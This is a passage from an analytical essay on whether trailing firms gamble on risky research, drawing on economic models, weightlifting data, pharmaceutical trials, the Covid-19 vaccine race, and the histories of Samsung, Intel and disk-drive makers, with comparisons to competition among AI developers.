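If one path is slightly more promising, the leader takes it more than half the time and the laggard less than half. The laggard gives up some average progress to take a different path from the leader, so the gap tends to widen. For instance, if the leader's path succeeds 50 percent of the time and the laggard's 40 percent, the gap narrows 20 percent of the time and widens 30 percent of the time. The laggard would have no chance of narrowing the gap if it took the leader's path. If one path is much better, both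 firms take it.

Copying works less well when the results are only loosely related. In the earlier normally distributed example, the laggard takes a project with a spread of 2 and wins 31 percent of the time against a cautious leader. If the leader starts a similar project, also with a spread of 2, the spread of the difference between their results becomes √(2² + 2² − 2 × *ρ* × 2 × 2), where *ρ* is the correlation between the results, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always rise and fall together.

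With a correlation of 0.9, the laggard's chance falls to 13 percent. With no correlation, it rises to 36 percent, because the leader has added its own gamble without cancelling the laggard's. Copying helps the leader only if the correlation is above about 0.47. A new training method might meet this condition if the main uncertainty is whether it works at all. If success depends more on the skill or luck of the team that tries it, the leader would do better to continue with its own plan.

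The leader also needs to know what the laggard is trying. Cabral conjectures that a leader would gain a further advantage by seeing its rival's choice before making its own, and that a laggard would gain some advantage by seeing the leader's choice first. A laggard can therefore protect its risky approach by keeping its research plans secret.

A leader with enough extra compute can copy a laggard's project while continuing its own work. The leader in the opening example has twice the laggard's compute, so it could use half for each. Its own work would then take about 17 months instead of 12, by the earlier rule that twice the compute makes research 1.4 times as fast. That is still less than the 21 months the laggard would need without the gamble. But the leader would have used up most of its advantage to guard against one rival, and if several laggards each tried something different, it could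 not copy them all. Cabral suspects that research races are much more complicated with more than two firms, as sailing races are with more than two boats.

An established firm may adopt an unproven technology for the same defensive reason. Schivardi and Schneider (2008) model firms deciding whether to switch to a new design of unknown quality. If all firms use the same design, none can gain a large advantage from it, however good it turns out to be. Firms with a large market share to protect should therefore be more willing to adopt it. As their share falls, they have less to lose and become more willing to take risks.

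### Whether rivals take too much risk

A trailing firm's risky project may be good for the firm and bad for everyone else, or the reverse. Economists usually judge this by comparing the projects that competing firms choose with the projects that would be best for society. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (1987) uses this comparison to examine whether competition leads rivals to take excessive risks and whether it leads them to choose projects that are too similar.

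De Meza and Klette (1986), in *Is the market biased against risky R&D?*, analyse a winner-takes-all patent race. They find that if invention times have a symmetric distribution, firms' projects are never safer than would be best for society, and may be riskier. This contradicted an earlier result of Dasgupta and Stiglitz. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Distributional Competition*, credits de Meza and Klette and Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986) with showing that a prize for coming first can distort both how risky research is and how much of it is duplicated.

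Whitmeyer's own model lets each firm choose any distribution of breakthrough times, at a cost. When identical firms compete, they choose distributions that make a breakthrough by any given date more likely than it would be under a social planner's choice. They do this because a firm that finishes one day before its rival gets the whole prize, while society gains only one day. The result concerns speed, and because the firms are identical, it cannot show whether a laggard's risk-taking is more excessive than a leader's.

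Other models imply the opposite. Cabral (1994), in *Bias in Market Research-and-Development Portfolios*, finds that firms competing to develop new products take less risk than would be best for society. Färnstrand Damsgaard, Norbäck and colleagues (2017), in *Why Entrepreneurs Choose Risky R&D Projects*, conclude that entrepreneurs choose risky projects, but not risky enough. Leaving accidents aside, the theory therefore gives no general reason to think that competition makes research too risky.

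A small example shows how projects can be too similar. Two equal firms compete for one prize. One research path succeeds half the time and the other, independently, a quarter of the time. If both firms succeed, a coin toss decides the winner. If both take the better path, as in Cabral's model, they succeed or fail together, so the chance of a discovery is 50 percent and each firm wins 25 percent of the time. If one firm moved to the weaker path, the chance of a discovery would rise to 62.5 percent, which would benefit society, but that firm's chance of winning would fall to 19 percent, so neither firm moves.

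Now suppose one firm is ahead and wins whenever both succeed. The laggard cannot win on the better path, but it wins 12.5 percent of the time on the weaker one. It therefore switches to the weaker path, which makes the discovery more likely. A laggard's riskier research can thus benefit society if the laggard bears the losses from failure. The case for discouraging such research is much stronger when a failure could cause a disaster.

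### Evidence from contests

Researchers can rarely see how much risk a company intended to take, but they can in weightlifting, where athletes declare a weight before every attempt. Each lifter gets three attempts at each of two lifts, the snatch and the clean and jerk, and the heaviest successful lift of each kind counts towards the final score. Choosing a heavier weight offers a larger gain but a higher chance of failure.

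Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, collected 41,550 weightlifting attempts by 3,763 athletes at Olympic Games and World and European Championships between 1990 and 2006. They compared the weights each athlete announced at different ranks within the same competition, so differences in strength between athletes do not affect the comparison. Ranks change enough to allow this, since an athlete's best and worst ranks in a competition are 6.4 places apart on average.

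Athletes take more risk as their rank falls from first place to sixth. An athlete announces at least 1.8 kilograms more in sixth place than in first, about half the average increase between attempts. That estimate accounts for the effect of earlier attempts on an athlete's current rank. A simpler comparison gives 0.9 kilograms, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The largest differences between neighbouring ranks are between first and second place and between third and fourth, where a medal is at stake. Genakos and Pagliero calculate that a cautious person would refuse the gamble of a heavier announcement if only the weight lifted mattered, but rank gives athletes a reason to accept it.

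Below sixth place, risk-taking declines, and from about seventeenth place down it is no higher than in first. Genakos and Pagliero explain that athletes this far behind have little chance of catching the leaders and gain little from a small change in rank. This pattern resembles Liu's model, in which firms beyond a certain distance stop trying, more than the football example, in which teams with the largest deficits should throw the longest passes.

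Athletes also perform worse when they lead. An athlete in sixth place is at least 10 percent more likely to lift a given weight than the same athlete in first, which Genakos and Pagliero attribute to pressure. This gives trailing competitors an advantage that the theory leaves out, although pressure may not affect an AI company's research the way it affects a single lift.

Evidence from other contests is mixed. Genakos and Pagliero cite research in which mutual funds that were doing badly at mid-year went on to make more volatile investments, and a study in which losing soccer teams were more likely to make risky substitutions. Mueller-Langer and Andreoli-Versbach (2013), in *Leading-effect vs. Risk-taking in Dynamic Tournaments*, examined whether professional soccer teams that are behind after the first of two matches take more risks in the second. The published version, *Leading effect,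 risk taking and sabotage in two stage tournaments*, reports no support for the idea that teams gamble because they have nothing to lose. Soccer may be a weaker test because an observer has to infer a team's risk-taking from what happens on the field.

Laboratory tournaments can directly test the effect of copying. In *Risk-taking tournaments*, Nieken and Sliwka (2010) had two players choose simultaneously between a safe and a risky strategy, sometimes with one player already in the lead. Their theory, which covers every degree of correlation between the risky results, predicts that both the correlation and the size of the lead affect who gambles. In an example with normally distributed risky results, the safe strategy gives a certain result equal to the risky one's average. A leader whose rival gambles should then gamble too if the correlation is above one half, and play safe if it is below.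 The players mostly behaved as the theory predicted, which suggests that people understand the value of copying a rival, at least in a simple game.

Schedlinsky, Sommer and Wöhrmann (2016), in *Risk-taking in tournaments*, found that people took more risk when a smaller proportion of contestants could win. Similarly, in Whitmeyer's model of contests with rank-based rewards, more unequal prizes produce results that are better on average but riskier. Falling behind had a related effect in Fernández Domingos and Han's AI race experiment.

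## Laggards in drug development

Sporting contests and laboratory games last minutes or hours, but drug companies compete for years with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake. Public records of their trials show which companies were ahead, which stopped and which succeeded.

A company tests a new drug on people in three phases. Phase I checks safety, usually on fewer than 30 patients. Phase II tests up to a few hundred and gives the first real evidence of whether the drug works. Phase III may involve thousands. *Organizational Scope and Investment* (Guedj and Scharfstein, 2004) cites average costs of $15 million, $24 million and $86 million for the three phases, in 2000 dollars. *Trials and Terminations* (Krieger, 2021) cites figures showing that 32 percent of drugs that enter phase II go on to phase III, and only 16 percent win approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).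 A company cannot sell a drug in the United States without that approval, so a laggard would gain nothing by skipping a phase. Instead, it takes risks in choosing which drugs to test and when to give up on them.

### Whether companies react to their rivals

In most patent-race models, a firm's effort depends on how its rivals are doing. Cockburn and Henderson tested this in *Racing To Invest?* (1994) with confidential records from ten major drug companies, which did about a quarter of the world's drug research. The records covered more than 17 years and listed spending on individual programmes, such as one type of blood-pressure drug. A scientific discovery can prompt every company to spend more at once, which would look like racing, so they adjusted for such discoveries, partly by tracking the most cited life-science papers each year.

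They found almost no sign of racing. The weak correlation between rivals' spending disappeared once the researchers accounted for scientific opportunities. In a chapter of *Risk and Return* (1999), a collection from Britain's Office of Health Economics, Cockburn says that the best predictor of a company's spending on a programme was its spending the year before.

Companies also did not lose out when their rivals succeeded. A company whose rivals won 10 percent more important patents per dollar than average won about 2 percent more itself. If the number of possible discoveries were fixed, each one would leave fewer for other companies. The result fits models in which laggards learn from leaders better than it fits a race for one prize, and Cockburn notes that drug research offers many prizes.

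Cockburn also raises the possibility that there was no racing because laggards had given up early, as in the preemption models, so neither side had any reason to react to the other. The study covers only drug discovery, before human trials begin.

### Racing or imitating

A *follow-on* drug works the same way as a drug already on the market, or has a similar chemical structure. Critics of the industry often describe these drugs as copies of proven successes. If these critics are right, laggards wait for another company to take the risk, rather than racing or taking the risk themselves.

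DiMasi and Faden (2011), in *Competitiveness in follow-on drug R&D*, examined the development and patent histories of new drug classes over five decades and concluded that most follow-on drugs had been in a race. An industry association helped pay for the work, and the conclusion suits the industry, but the dates support it. Mezher (2015), in *Competition Quickly Follows First-In-Class Approvals*, reports later research on 40 drug classes by DiMasi's group at Tufts University. In classes where the first drug was approved between 2005 and 2011, 90 percent of the later drugs had at least entered phase I by the time of that approval, and 57 percent had reached phase III. Every later drug already had a patent application somewhere in the world, according to Pharmaceutical Executive's *Drug Companies in Competitive Development Races to be First to Market* (2015).

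Companies in these races often overtake each other. DiMasi's research centre, Tufts CSDD (2009), reported that since the early 1990s, nearly one in three follow-on drugs had entered human trials before the drug that reached the market first.

The failure rate helps explain why. Suppose two companies work equally fast, but one takes its drug into phase II some months after the other. Each drug has a 16 percent chance of approval. If the two results are independent, the leader's drug fails and the laggard's succeeds 0.84 × 0.16, or about 13 percent, of the time. The laggard is therefore first to market in about 46 percent of the races that either company wins, without taking any extra risk. As in the two-stage model of Fudenberg and colleagues, this gives the laggard a good reason to stay in the race.

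Coming second also has value. Applied Clinical Trials reports that the median gap between the first and second drugs in a class fell from 4.7 years for classes that opened between 1998 and 2004 to 2.3 years for those that opened between 2005 and 2011. A first approval can attract other companies by showing that an approach works, according to the USC Schaeffer Center's *Impacts of First in Class Drug Approvals on Future In Class Innovation* (2024). But if the first drug is very effective, fewer patients volunteer to test another, which makes the laggard's trials more expensive.

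The Tufts figures cannot show how often laggards quit, because they include only drugs that won approval. They leave out any drug that a company abandoned because a rival was ahead.

### When a rival's drug fails

Krieger's study covers 10,639 projects, including abandoned ones, that entered phase II between 1997 and 2014. Each project is a drug tested against a particular disease. Krieger compared how often companies dropped a project in the six months after a rival's failure with how often they dropped projects of the same age, for the same disease, when no rival had recently failed.

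A rival's failure has two opposite effects. It leaves a larger share of the market for everyone else, but it may also mean that the scientific idea is wrong. The second effect proved stronger:

| The failed rival drug | Change in the rate at which companies drop their own project |
|---|---|
| Same disease, same biological mechanism | up 109% |
| Different disease, same mechanism | up 17% |
| Same disease, different mechanism | no significant change |

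In 2018, for example, Incyte announced that its cancer drug epacadostat had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of a drug with the same mechanism, and Bristol-Myers ended three trials of another such drug, which it had acquired in a $1.25 billion deal.

These results support Cabral's assumption that firms on the same research path tend to succeed or fail together. They also imply that the 46 percent chance calculated above is too high, because a laggard whose drug works like the leader's is less likely to succeed after the leader fails. A laggard that wants to profit from the leader's failures should try a different mechanism.

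Still, most companies carry on. They drop about 1.2 percent of phase II projects in an average quarter, so even at double that rate, only about 5 percent stop within six months of the bad news. Followers and leaders react in much the same way, which doesn't support the idea that being behind makes a company more stubborn. But where few companies are working on a disease, the loss of a rival with a different mechanism makes the others more likely to continue, as the models of discouragement imply.

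Krieger also found that companies with more than five rivals using the same mechanism dropped their projects at a 24 percent higher rate throughout phase II. One explanation is that these companies start weaker projects because they expect to learn from one another's results and can stop early if those results are bad.

### Small companies with weak candidates

Guedj and Scharfstein come closer to testing whether companies with fewer resources gamble. They followed 235 cancer drugs that publicly traded companies began testing between 1990 and 2002. Of these, 96 belonged to small companies, with annual revenue below $30 million and usually only one or two drugs in development. The other 139 belonged to established companies.

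The small companies moved 61 percent of their drugs from phase I to phase II within two years, compared with 45 percent for the established ones, but their drugs did worse in phase II. Tumours shrank in about 6 percent of patients in the small companies' phase II trials, compared with 12 percent in the established companies' trials. Only 14 percent of the small companies' phase II drugs reached phase III within three years, compared with 35 percent of the established companies'. Overall, 8 percent of the small companies' drugs got from phase I to phase III on this timetable, compared with 16 percent for the established companies.

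Nothing in the data suggests that the small companies accepted a higher risk of failure in pursuit of a larger reward, as a laggard might. Their drugs were no more novel than the others and did not target larger markets. The seven that reached the market averaged $108 million in sales in their third year, compared with $204 million for 17 drugs from established companies. With only seven successes, however, one very profitable drug could have changed the small companies' average.

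Guedj and Scharfstein think that the managers were protecting their jobs. Suppose a phase II trial costs *I* and succeeds with probability *p*. The drug is worth *X* if the trial succeeds, and the company could sell it today for *A*. Shareholders want to continue only if *pX* − *I* is at least *A*. Managers who would lose a private benefit *b* by stopping want to continue if *pX* − *I* + *b* is at least *A*, so they accept a lower chance of success. An established company can move its managers to another drug, which makes *b* small. Overconfidence would have the same effect as a private benefit.

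Having more cash made the problem worse. Small companies with at least $30 million in cash took 76 percent of their drugs into phase II, and only one of those 31 drugs reached phase III. The figures imply that small companies with less cash advanced about half their drugs, and that a quarter of those reached phase III. If desperation had driven these decisions, the companies with less cash would have advanced more of their drugs, and a smaller share would have reached phase III. Investors apparently refused to fund the weakest trials when companies had to ask them for money.

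The comparison is flawed because companies choose which drugs to test. *A Breath of Fresh Air?*, which analyses more than 3,000 drug projects, stresses that this choice depends on commercial prospects as well as scientific promise. The small companies may have had weaker drugs from the start, although Guedj and Scharfstein's findings hardly changed when they allowed for phase I results. Li's 2025 conference paper, *Agency Problem in Learning*, also points to the companies' incentives. It argues that a biotech company that raises money round by round considers only the cost of the next stage, and so continues after fairly bad news that would stop a large company.

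Companies seem more likely to develop novel drugs when they have money than when they are desperate. Li and Papanikolaou (2025) find that firms are reluctant to develop such drugs because drugs based on established science are easier to evaluate and much of what a company learns from a novel drug helps others. Conter and Ion (2025) cite evidence that companies invested more in novel drugs after an expansion of US government drug insurance eased their finances. Both findings are consistent with the models in which competing firms take too little research risk, and neither suggests that a shortage of money leads a company to take more.

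Some Chinese companies have gained on their rivals by taking more moderate risks. Akeso combined two known mechanisms in a single cancer drug, ivonescimab, so it did not have to bet on an untried biological idea. In a trial of 398 lung-cancer patients, which the company reported in 2024, the disease took a median of 11.1 months to progress on ivonescimab, compared with 5.8 months on Keytruda, the market leader from the US company Merck. The trial took place only in China, and slower progression does not always mean longer survival. A laggard also has less need to take large risks if it can test ideas faster than the leader. Chinese companies can start trials quickly because, since 2018, China's regulator has let them begin if it raises no objection within 60 working days.

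### The Covid-19 vaccine race

The best-known case of small drug companies beating large ones is the race for a Covid-19 vaccine in 2020. When Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January, neither Moderna, an American company with about 800 employees, nor the German company BioNTech had brought a medicine to market. Both worked with messenger RNA (mRNA), which carries instructions for making proteins. An mRNA vaccine causes cells to make a harmless piece of the virus, which the immune system learns to recognise. No regulator had yet approved one. By the end of December, the FDA had authorised both companies' vaccines, while Merck, Sanofi and GSK, three of the world's largest vaccine makers, had no authorised vaccine against the virus.

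The two companies had fewer resources than these rivals, but everyone started at almost the same time because nobody could design a vaccine before the genome was available. The case therefore shows how a company can overcome a resource deficit, but it offers little evidence about how to overcome a rival's lead.

mRNA technology made vaccine design very fast. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) chose their sequence on January 13 and injected the first volunteer on March 16, 63 days later. Sanofi and GSK, which had to produce a protein in cells, began human tests in September. But other methods were fast too. CanSino, a Chinese company that used a modified cold virus, also began human tests on March 16. The state-owned Sinopharm used killed coronavirus, one of the oldest methods, and started its phase III trial in mid-July, before Moderna or BioNTech. The vaccines differed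 more clearly in efficacy. Moderna and BioNTech reported that theirs prevented about 95 percent of symptomatic cases, while Sinopharm reported 79 percent.

**Public money** covered much of Moderna's financial risk. The US government committed up to $955 million for development and ordered $1.5 billion worth of doses in August, before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. This let Moderna build up production during the trials. Germany granted BioNTech up to €375 million. Governments also funded companies that finished late or failed, so money alone does not explain which companies succeeded first.

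BioNTech was a small company, but it beat the industry with the help of a large partner. Pfizer, itself a leading vaccine maker, joined in March, agreed to pay $185 million upfront and ran a trial of about 44,000 people. Moderna had no such partner, but it had help from the NIH and a contract manufacturer, and it won authorisation only a week later. Apparently, either a partner or a government could make up for a small company's lack of resources.

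Luck helped in several ways. NIH scientists had already learned from a related virus how to hold the key protein in the right shape. Infections surged in the United States that autumn, so the trials soon had enough cases to compare the vaccinated and unvaccinated groups. AstraZeneca, which was testing Oxford University's vaccine, had to halt its US trial for more than six weeks after a volunteer fell ill.

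CureVac offers the closest comparison. It was a small German company that had worked on mRNA since 2000, longer than either winner, and the German government invested €300 million in it in June 2020. Its vaccine prevented only 48 percent of cases. CureVac used unmodified RNA, while Moderna and BioNTech altered one of its chemical building blocks, and it gave a smaller dose. Its trial also ran later, against newer variants of the virus. Other small developers lost as well, and so did some of the giants:

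| Developer | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CureVac | mRNA | Withdrew its application in October 2021 |
| Inovio | DNA | Lost US military funding for its final trial in April 2021 |
| University of Queensland and CSL | Protein | Stopped in December 2020 because the vaccine caused false positive HIV tests |
| Novavax | Protein | Effective, but had no US authorisation until July 2022 |
| Merck | Two modified viruses | Stopped both in January 2021 after weak immune responses |
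| Sanofi and GSK | Protein | Too weak a dose in early tests; European approval in November 2022 |

A history that covers only Moderna and BioNTech would make an unproven technology look like a good bet for any small company. If 40 trailing companies each try a gamble that works 5 percent of the time, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^40, or 87 percent. A success is therefore likely even though each company will probably fail. To judge the gamble, one has to count everyone who tried it, as Krieger did and as Guedj and Scharfstein did. By December 2020, more than 50 Covid-19 vaccines were in human trials and more than 150 others were at earlier stages.

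Even drugs that succeed usually spend longer in trials if their technology is unproven. *Timelines of translational science* examined 102 drugs that the FDA approved between 2010 and 2014. Drugs that entered trials before their underlying technology was mature spent an average of 11.5 years in them, compared with 8.5 years for the rest. In an ordinary race, a laggard that chose an immature technology would expect to fall further behind.

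Moderna and BioNTech took research and financial risks, but they did not skip phase III. Russia cut safety testing to register its Sputnik V vaccine on August 11, 2020, after trials on 76 people and almost four months before any Western regulator authorised a vaccine. The Russian state had paid for the vaccine and also decided whether it was safe enough to use, so it had more reason to hurry than an outside regulator would have had.

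### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

AI developers are closer to Russia's position than to Moderna's. They mostly decide for themselves how much testing a model needs, especially before they use it in their own research. A trailing AI developer can therefore gain time by cutting safety testing in ways the FDA would not accept from a drug company. The pharmaceutical record provides almost no evidence of how often companies would make such cuts if they were free to.

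The harm from a bad drug is also easier to contain than the shared risks of AI. A failed trial mainly hurts its volunteers, who have agreed to take part, and the company's investors. Independent experts watch the results and can stop the trial.

Patents stop a drug laggard from selling the leader's molecule but leave it free to develop another with the same mechanism, so several companies can profit from one idea. An AI laggard can copy the leader more directly, through distillation, but there may be no reward for coming second.

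The largest difference between drug and AI development may be what happens after a leader fails. A drug that fails in phase II is usually abandoned, which is why a laggard can be first to market without working faster. An AI company whose training run fails still has its chips, staff and previous model, and can try again within weeks or months. An AI laggard cannot count on the leader dropping out, so it needs a larger success of its own than a lagging drug company does.

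## Laggards in semiconductors and disk drives

Chip and disk drive makers resemble AI developers in that they can usually try again after a new product fails, because they still have their factories, engineers and older products. Both industries have gone through many generations of technology, so researchers can count how often firms that were behind moved first to the next one.

### Whether trailing firms innovate more

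Makers of hard disk drives have long competed to fit more data into less space. *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (Lerner, 1997) found that firms trailing the leader innovated more. The effect was weaker among firms that made drives for their own computers, and where many new firms were entering. Rivals' moves should matter less in both situations, so the trailing firms seem to have been reacting to competition.

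One explanation is that a leader with a better drive mostly replaces its own sales, while a trailing firm takes sales from others. But trailing firms can also learn from the leader, which makes their next improvement easier. And a firm can innovate often without passing the leader. According to *Knowledge Diffusion through Employee Mobility* (Franco and Filson, 2000), Lerner also found that in the 1970s and 1980s, laggards close behind the leaders tended to catch up, while those further behind were more likely to leave the industry. Liu's model predicts a similar split.

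Doraszelski's evidence that trailing computer makers try to catch up comes from Khanna (1995), in *Racing behavior technological evolution in the high-end computer industry*. These firms may only be trying to stay close to the best technology, which Gottinger (2001), in *Technological Races in Global Industries*, calls "frontier-sticking" and distinguishes from leapfrogging. Leapfrogging makes sense if the leader earns far more than a close follower, while frontier-sticking makes sense if passing the leader is very expensive or if the follower has a protected home market, as some Japanese computer makers did.

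The size of a firm's technological advances is a better indicator of risk than their number. *From Technology Race to Technology Marathon* (2017) finds that in the flat-panel display industry, the size of a firm's advance depended largely on how far the firm was below the industry average. But a large advance is risky only if it can fail, and many firms can make one safely by buying equipment that others have already proved.

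Later disk drive data look different. *Innovation Incentives and Competition in the Hard Disk Drive Industry* (Wu, 2011) compared makers between 2005 and 2010 by the capacity of their largest drives. In desktop drives, firms above the median added an average of 124 gigabytes a quarter, and firms below it added 99. Results varied so much between quarters that chance could easily explain the difference. Counting in gigabytes also favours leaders, because a 10 percent improvement adds more gigabytes to a large drive than to a small one. Still, the number of makers fell from ten to three in about a decade, and industry experts told Wu that the firms that left had been behind.

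### Why established firms moved late

Leaders sometimes fall behind because they have more to lose from a new product. Disk drives shrank in steps, from 14 inches across to 2.5, and each step required new designs and assembly lines. *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2013) followed 178 manufacturers over 23 years. Only about half the established firms ever moved to a new size, and those that did moved about two years later than new entrants.

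Igami then modelled the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives in desktop computers between 1981 and 1998, using 259 yearly observations of firms. In the model, three forces affect when an established firm adopts the new drive. *Cannibalisation* delays adoption, because the new drive takes sales from the firm's old one. The wish to discourage rivals speeds adoption up, and so does any cost advantage over entrants. Igami estimated all three forces, then removed them one at a time in simulations. The gap in the table is the difference between the share of entrants and the share of established firms that had adopted the new drive, averaged over the first half of the period.

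| Simulation | Gap in adoption, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All three forces present | 10.3 |
| No cannibalisation | 5.3 |
| No attempt to discourage rivals | 16.5 |
| Equal adoption costs for both kinds of firm | 51.7 |

Cannibalisation therefore explains about half of the delay. Igami (2017), the published version, raises this to at least 57 percent. The established firms' one-off cost of adopting the new technology was less than half that of entrants, who also had to set up in the industry. The established firms therefore seem to have been slow because they gained less from adopting it. These figures depend on the model, and standard errors could not be calculated for the 2013 paper's estimates of adoption costs.

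The estimated chance that an established firm would adopt the new drive in a given year peaked at 37 percent in 1988, then fell to 1 percent. By then about a dozen firms were making the drives, and a latecomer could expect little profit.

*Strategic Innovation and Technology Adoption in an Evolving Industry* finds that small firms in the industry pioneered new generations, while leaders in mature generations tended to stay ahead. A laggard in AI should not expect the same opportunity, because the leader has little reason to hold back a new model to protect sales of the old one. It can run the new model on the same chips and sell it to the same customers.

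### Samsung's memory chips

Samsung started making DRAM, the main working memory in computers, in 1983, using a design licensed from the American company Micron. Its first chip came about four years after those of the leading Japanese and American firms. By 1988, when it developed a four-megabit chip, the gap had shrunk to about six months.

Chipmakers had to choose between two designs for that generation. DRAM stores each bit as an electric charge, and a flat cell was becoming too small to hold enough charge. Makers could dig a trench into the silicon or stack layers on top. Samsung's chairman, Lee Kun-hee, chose stacking because he thought building up would be simpler than digging down. Stacks were also easier for engineers to inspect. Toshiba, which had led the previous generation, chose trenches and, by Samsung's account, had trouble producing them in volume.

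Stacking was only a moderate gamble, since Hitachi and Fujitsu chose it too. It may have helped Samsung pass Toshiba, but it cannot explain why Samsung also passed Hitachi and Fujitsu. Samsung set itself apart more in 1993, when it began mass-producing 16-megabit chips on eight-inch silicon wafers while most rivals still used six-inch ones. An eight-inch wafer has about 1.8 times the area of a six-inch wafer, so it holds many more chips. Lee later wrote that failure could have cost more than a trillion won, then about $1.2 billion. The gamble succeeded, and Samsung became the world's largest maker of memory chips that year.

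Samsung had fewer skilled people than its rivals at first, but it had the money to survive losses. When the price of its first type of DRAM fell from about $4 to about 30 cents in 1984 and 1985, profits from the group's other businesses covered the losses. It was also lucky. A 1986 trade agreement pushed up the price of Japanese chips in the United States, and Japanese makers cut investment after their country's financial bubble burst in the early 1990s. They could see that larger wafers made each chip cheaper, but many were unwilling to pay for new production lines.

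### Samsung's early change of transistor

Samsung tried to overtake a leader again in 2022, this time in the *foundry* business, which makes chips that other companies design. Taiwan's TSMC had about 54 percent of the market by revenue, and Samsung had about 16 percent.

A transistor is a switch, and its *gate* turns the current on and off. In the standard design, called FinFET, the gate touches the channel that carries the current on three sides. In a *gate-all-around* transistor it surrounds the channel completely, which reduces leakage when the switch is off. Both companies expected to need the new design eventually. Samsung adopted it for its 3-nanometre process, while TSMC kept FinFET for one more generation. (The nanometre figures are names for generations of technology and no longer match any measurement on the chip.)

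Samsung announced the start of production in June 2022, six months before TSMC's 3-nanometre process. But being first helps a foundry little if too few of its chips work, and press reports said that Samsung's *yield*, the share of chips on a wafer that work, was low. An early customer made chips for mining cryptocurrency, while Apple and other large buyers chose TSMC. By 2025 Samsung's share of the foundry market had fallen to about 7 percent, and TSMC's had risen to about 70 percent. TSMC switched to gate-all-around transistors in its 2-nanometre process, which entered volume production in late 2025, more than three years after Samsung's switch.

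Samsung's trouble was only partly due to the new transistor. Its previous process, which used FinFET, had also suffered from poor yields, and Qualcomm had already moved important phone chips to TSMC. A company that struggles with a familiar technology is in a weak position to pioneer a new one. Franco et al. (2009) found a similar pattern in disk drives, where entering a new generation early helped technically strong firms survive, but weak pioneers survived less often.

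Samsung's memory and phone businesses kept the foundry going, and the company gained experience it could use in its 2-nanometre process. In July 2025 it won a $16.5 billion contract to make chips for Tesla. The early switch therefore kept Samsung competing with TSMC, but three years of experience with the transistor did not put it ahead.

### Two gambles at Intel

Intel took the gamble while it was the leader. It brought FinFET transistors to market in 2012, two to three years before its main rivals. For its 10-nanometre process, it tried to fit 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area, instead of the usual doubling. Intel was taking longer to develop each generation and intended the larger steps to make up for the delay.

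The process combined several difficult changes. Intel used cobalt for some of the wiring, moved electrical contacts on top of the transistors, and printed the finest patterns in several passes because extreme ultraviolet machines were not ready. If each of four new features had an independent 80 percent chance of being ready on time, the chance that all four would be ready on time would be 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent.

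Intel had planned to produce these chips in 2016, but it shipped only a few in 2018 and didn't reach large volumes until 2019. TSMC, which had taken smaller steps, was by then producing 7-nanometre chips of similar density, and Intel's competitor AMD used them in its processors. Intel had given up its lead by choosing a riskier project than TSMC.

Intel survived easily at first, earning about $21 billion in both 2018 and 2019, mostly by selling improved versions of older chips. Later it had to gamble to catch up. In 2021 it promised five new manufacturing processes in four years, ending with one called 18A, and Pat Gelsinger, then its chief executive, said he had bet the whole company on 18A.

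Intel's 18A process introduced two major changes at once: gate-all-around transistors, and power lines on the back of the chip instead of among the signal wires on the front. TSMC adopted the new transistors first and left the power lines for a later process. Intel did reduce its risk, though, by first testing the new power lines with its older, proven transistors, so that engineers could trace any problem in the test to the power lines.

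Intel nearly ran out of money before its first 18A processors went on sale in January 2026. It lost $18.8 billion in 2024, and Gelsinger left that December. In 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10 percent, and Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion.

By late 2026 the technology was working, but the business still was not. By July, Intel had reportedly solved a problem with yields that varied between wafers (Shilov, 2026, *Intel 18A wafer-to-wafer yield issues fixed, report claims*). Yields reached 70 percent by November, according to *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer* (Shilov, 2026). That month Intel also announced its first outside customer for 18A, an unnamed company that will use an improved version called 18A-P (Rojas, 2026, *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process*). *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9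 billion loss* (Hsiao, 2026) describes lower manufacturing costs and unfinished work for outside customers.

A process that yields 70 percent on small chips may also yield much less on large ones. In a simple model with randomly placed defects, the yield is e^(−*AD*), where *A* is the chip's area and *D* is the number of defects per unit of area. If 70 percent of one-square-centimetre chips work, only 0.7⁴, or 24 percent, of four-square-centimetre chips will be free of defects. Makers can save some of the defective chips by switching off the faulty parts. But the chips that train AI models are among the largest made, so their designers have good reason to wait until the defect rate falls.

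### Why one failed generation costs years

A wafer goes through more than a thousand steps and spends about three months in the factory. An engineer who changes an early step may have to wait that long to learn whether the finished chips are better. Six such changes, each depending on the result of the last, would take 18 months. Engineers save time by testing partly finished wafers and trying several changes at once, but some faults appear only in finished chips.

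Customers add to the delay because they design each chip for one particular process, usually chosen years before the chip goes on sale. If the process is late, they cannot simply move the design to another factory. Even Intel, which designs its own chips, had tied its new processor designs to the 10-nanometre process, so it kept selling desktop processors based on a 2015 design until 2021, when it adapted a newer design to its older process.

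A foundry that loses customers makes fewer wafers, so it has fewer chances to find defects and less revenue to pay for the next process. Meanwhile, the leader learns from the customers it has won. This can make a second attempt to overtake the leader harder than the first.

### Money for another attempt

Samsung's memory business and Intel could both afford to continue after costly mistakes or years of losses, but Qimonda, a German DRAM maker, could not. It had stayed with trench cells until 2008, when it announced a switch to stacked cells with a new layout that buried some of the wiring in the silicon. Memory prices then collapsed, and Qimonda filed for insolvency in January 2009, before it could produce the new chips in volume. It had picked a winning design, and its larger rivals later adopted buried wiring themselves.

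Reserves matter less if each failure also puts the laggard further behind. The untried training method from the opening section is a four-month project with a 20 percent chance of success. The laggard starts three months behind, so a success puts it two months ahead and a failure leaves it six months behind. If it fails once and then succeeds, it is still one month behind. Three attempts over a year raise its chance of getting ahead at some point from 20 percent to only about 23 percent.

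The laggard would have much better odds if it tried three different methods at once. If each had a 20 percent chance of success and their results were independent, at least one would succeed 49 percent of the time (1 − 0.8³). But this takes three times the compute, unless smaller experiments can show early which method works. A leader with more resources can run parallel attempts more easily, so this strategy helps a laggard mainly when it has the backing of a wealthy parent company or a government.

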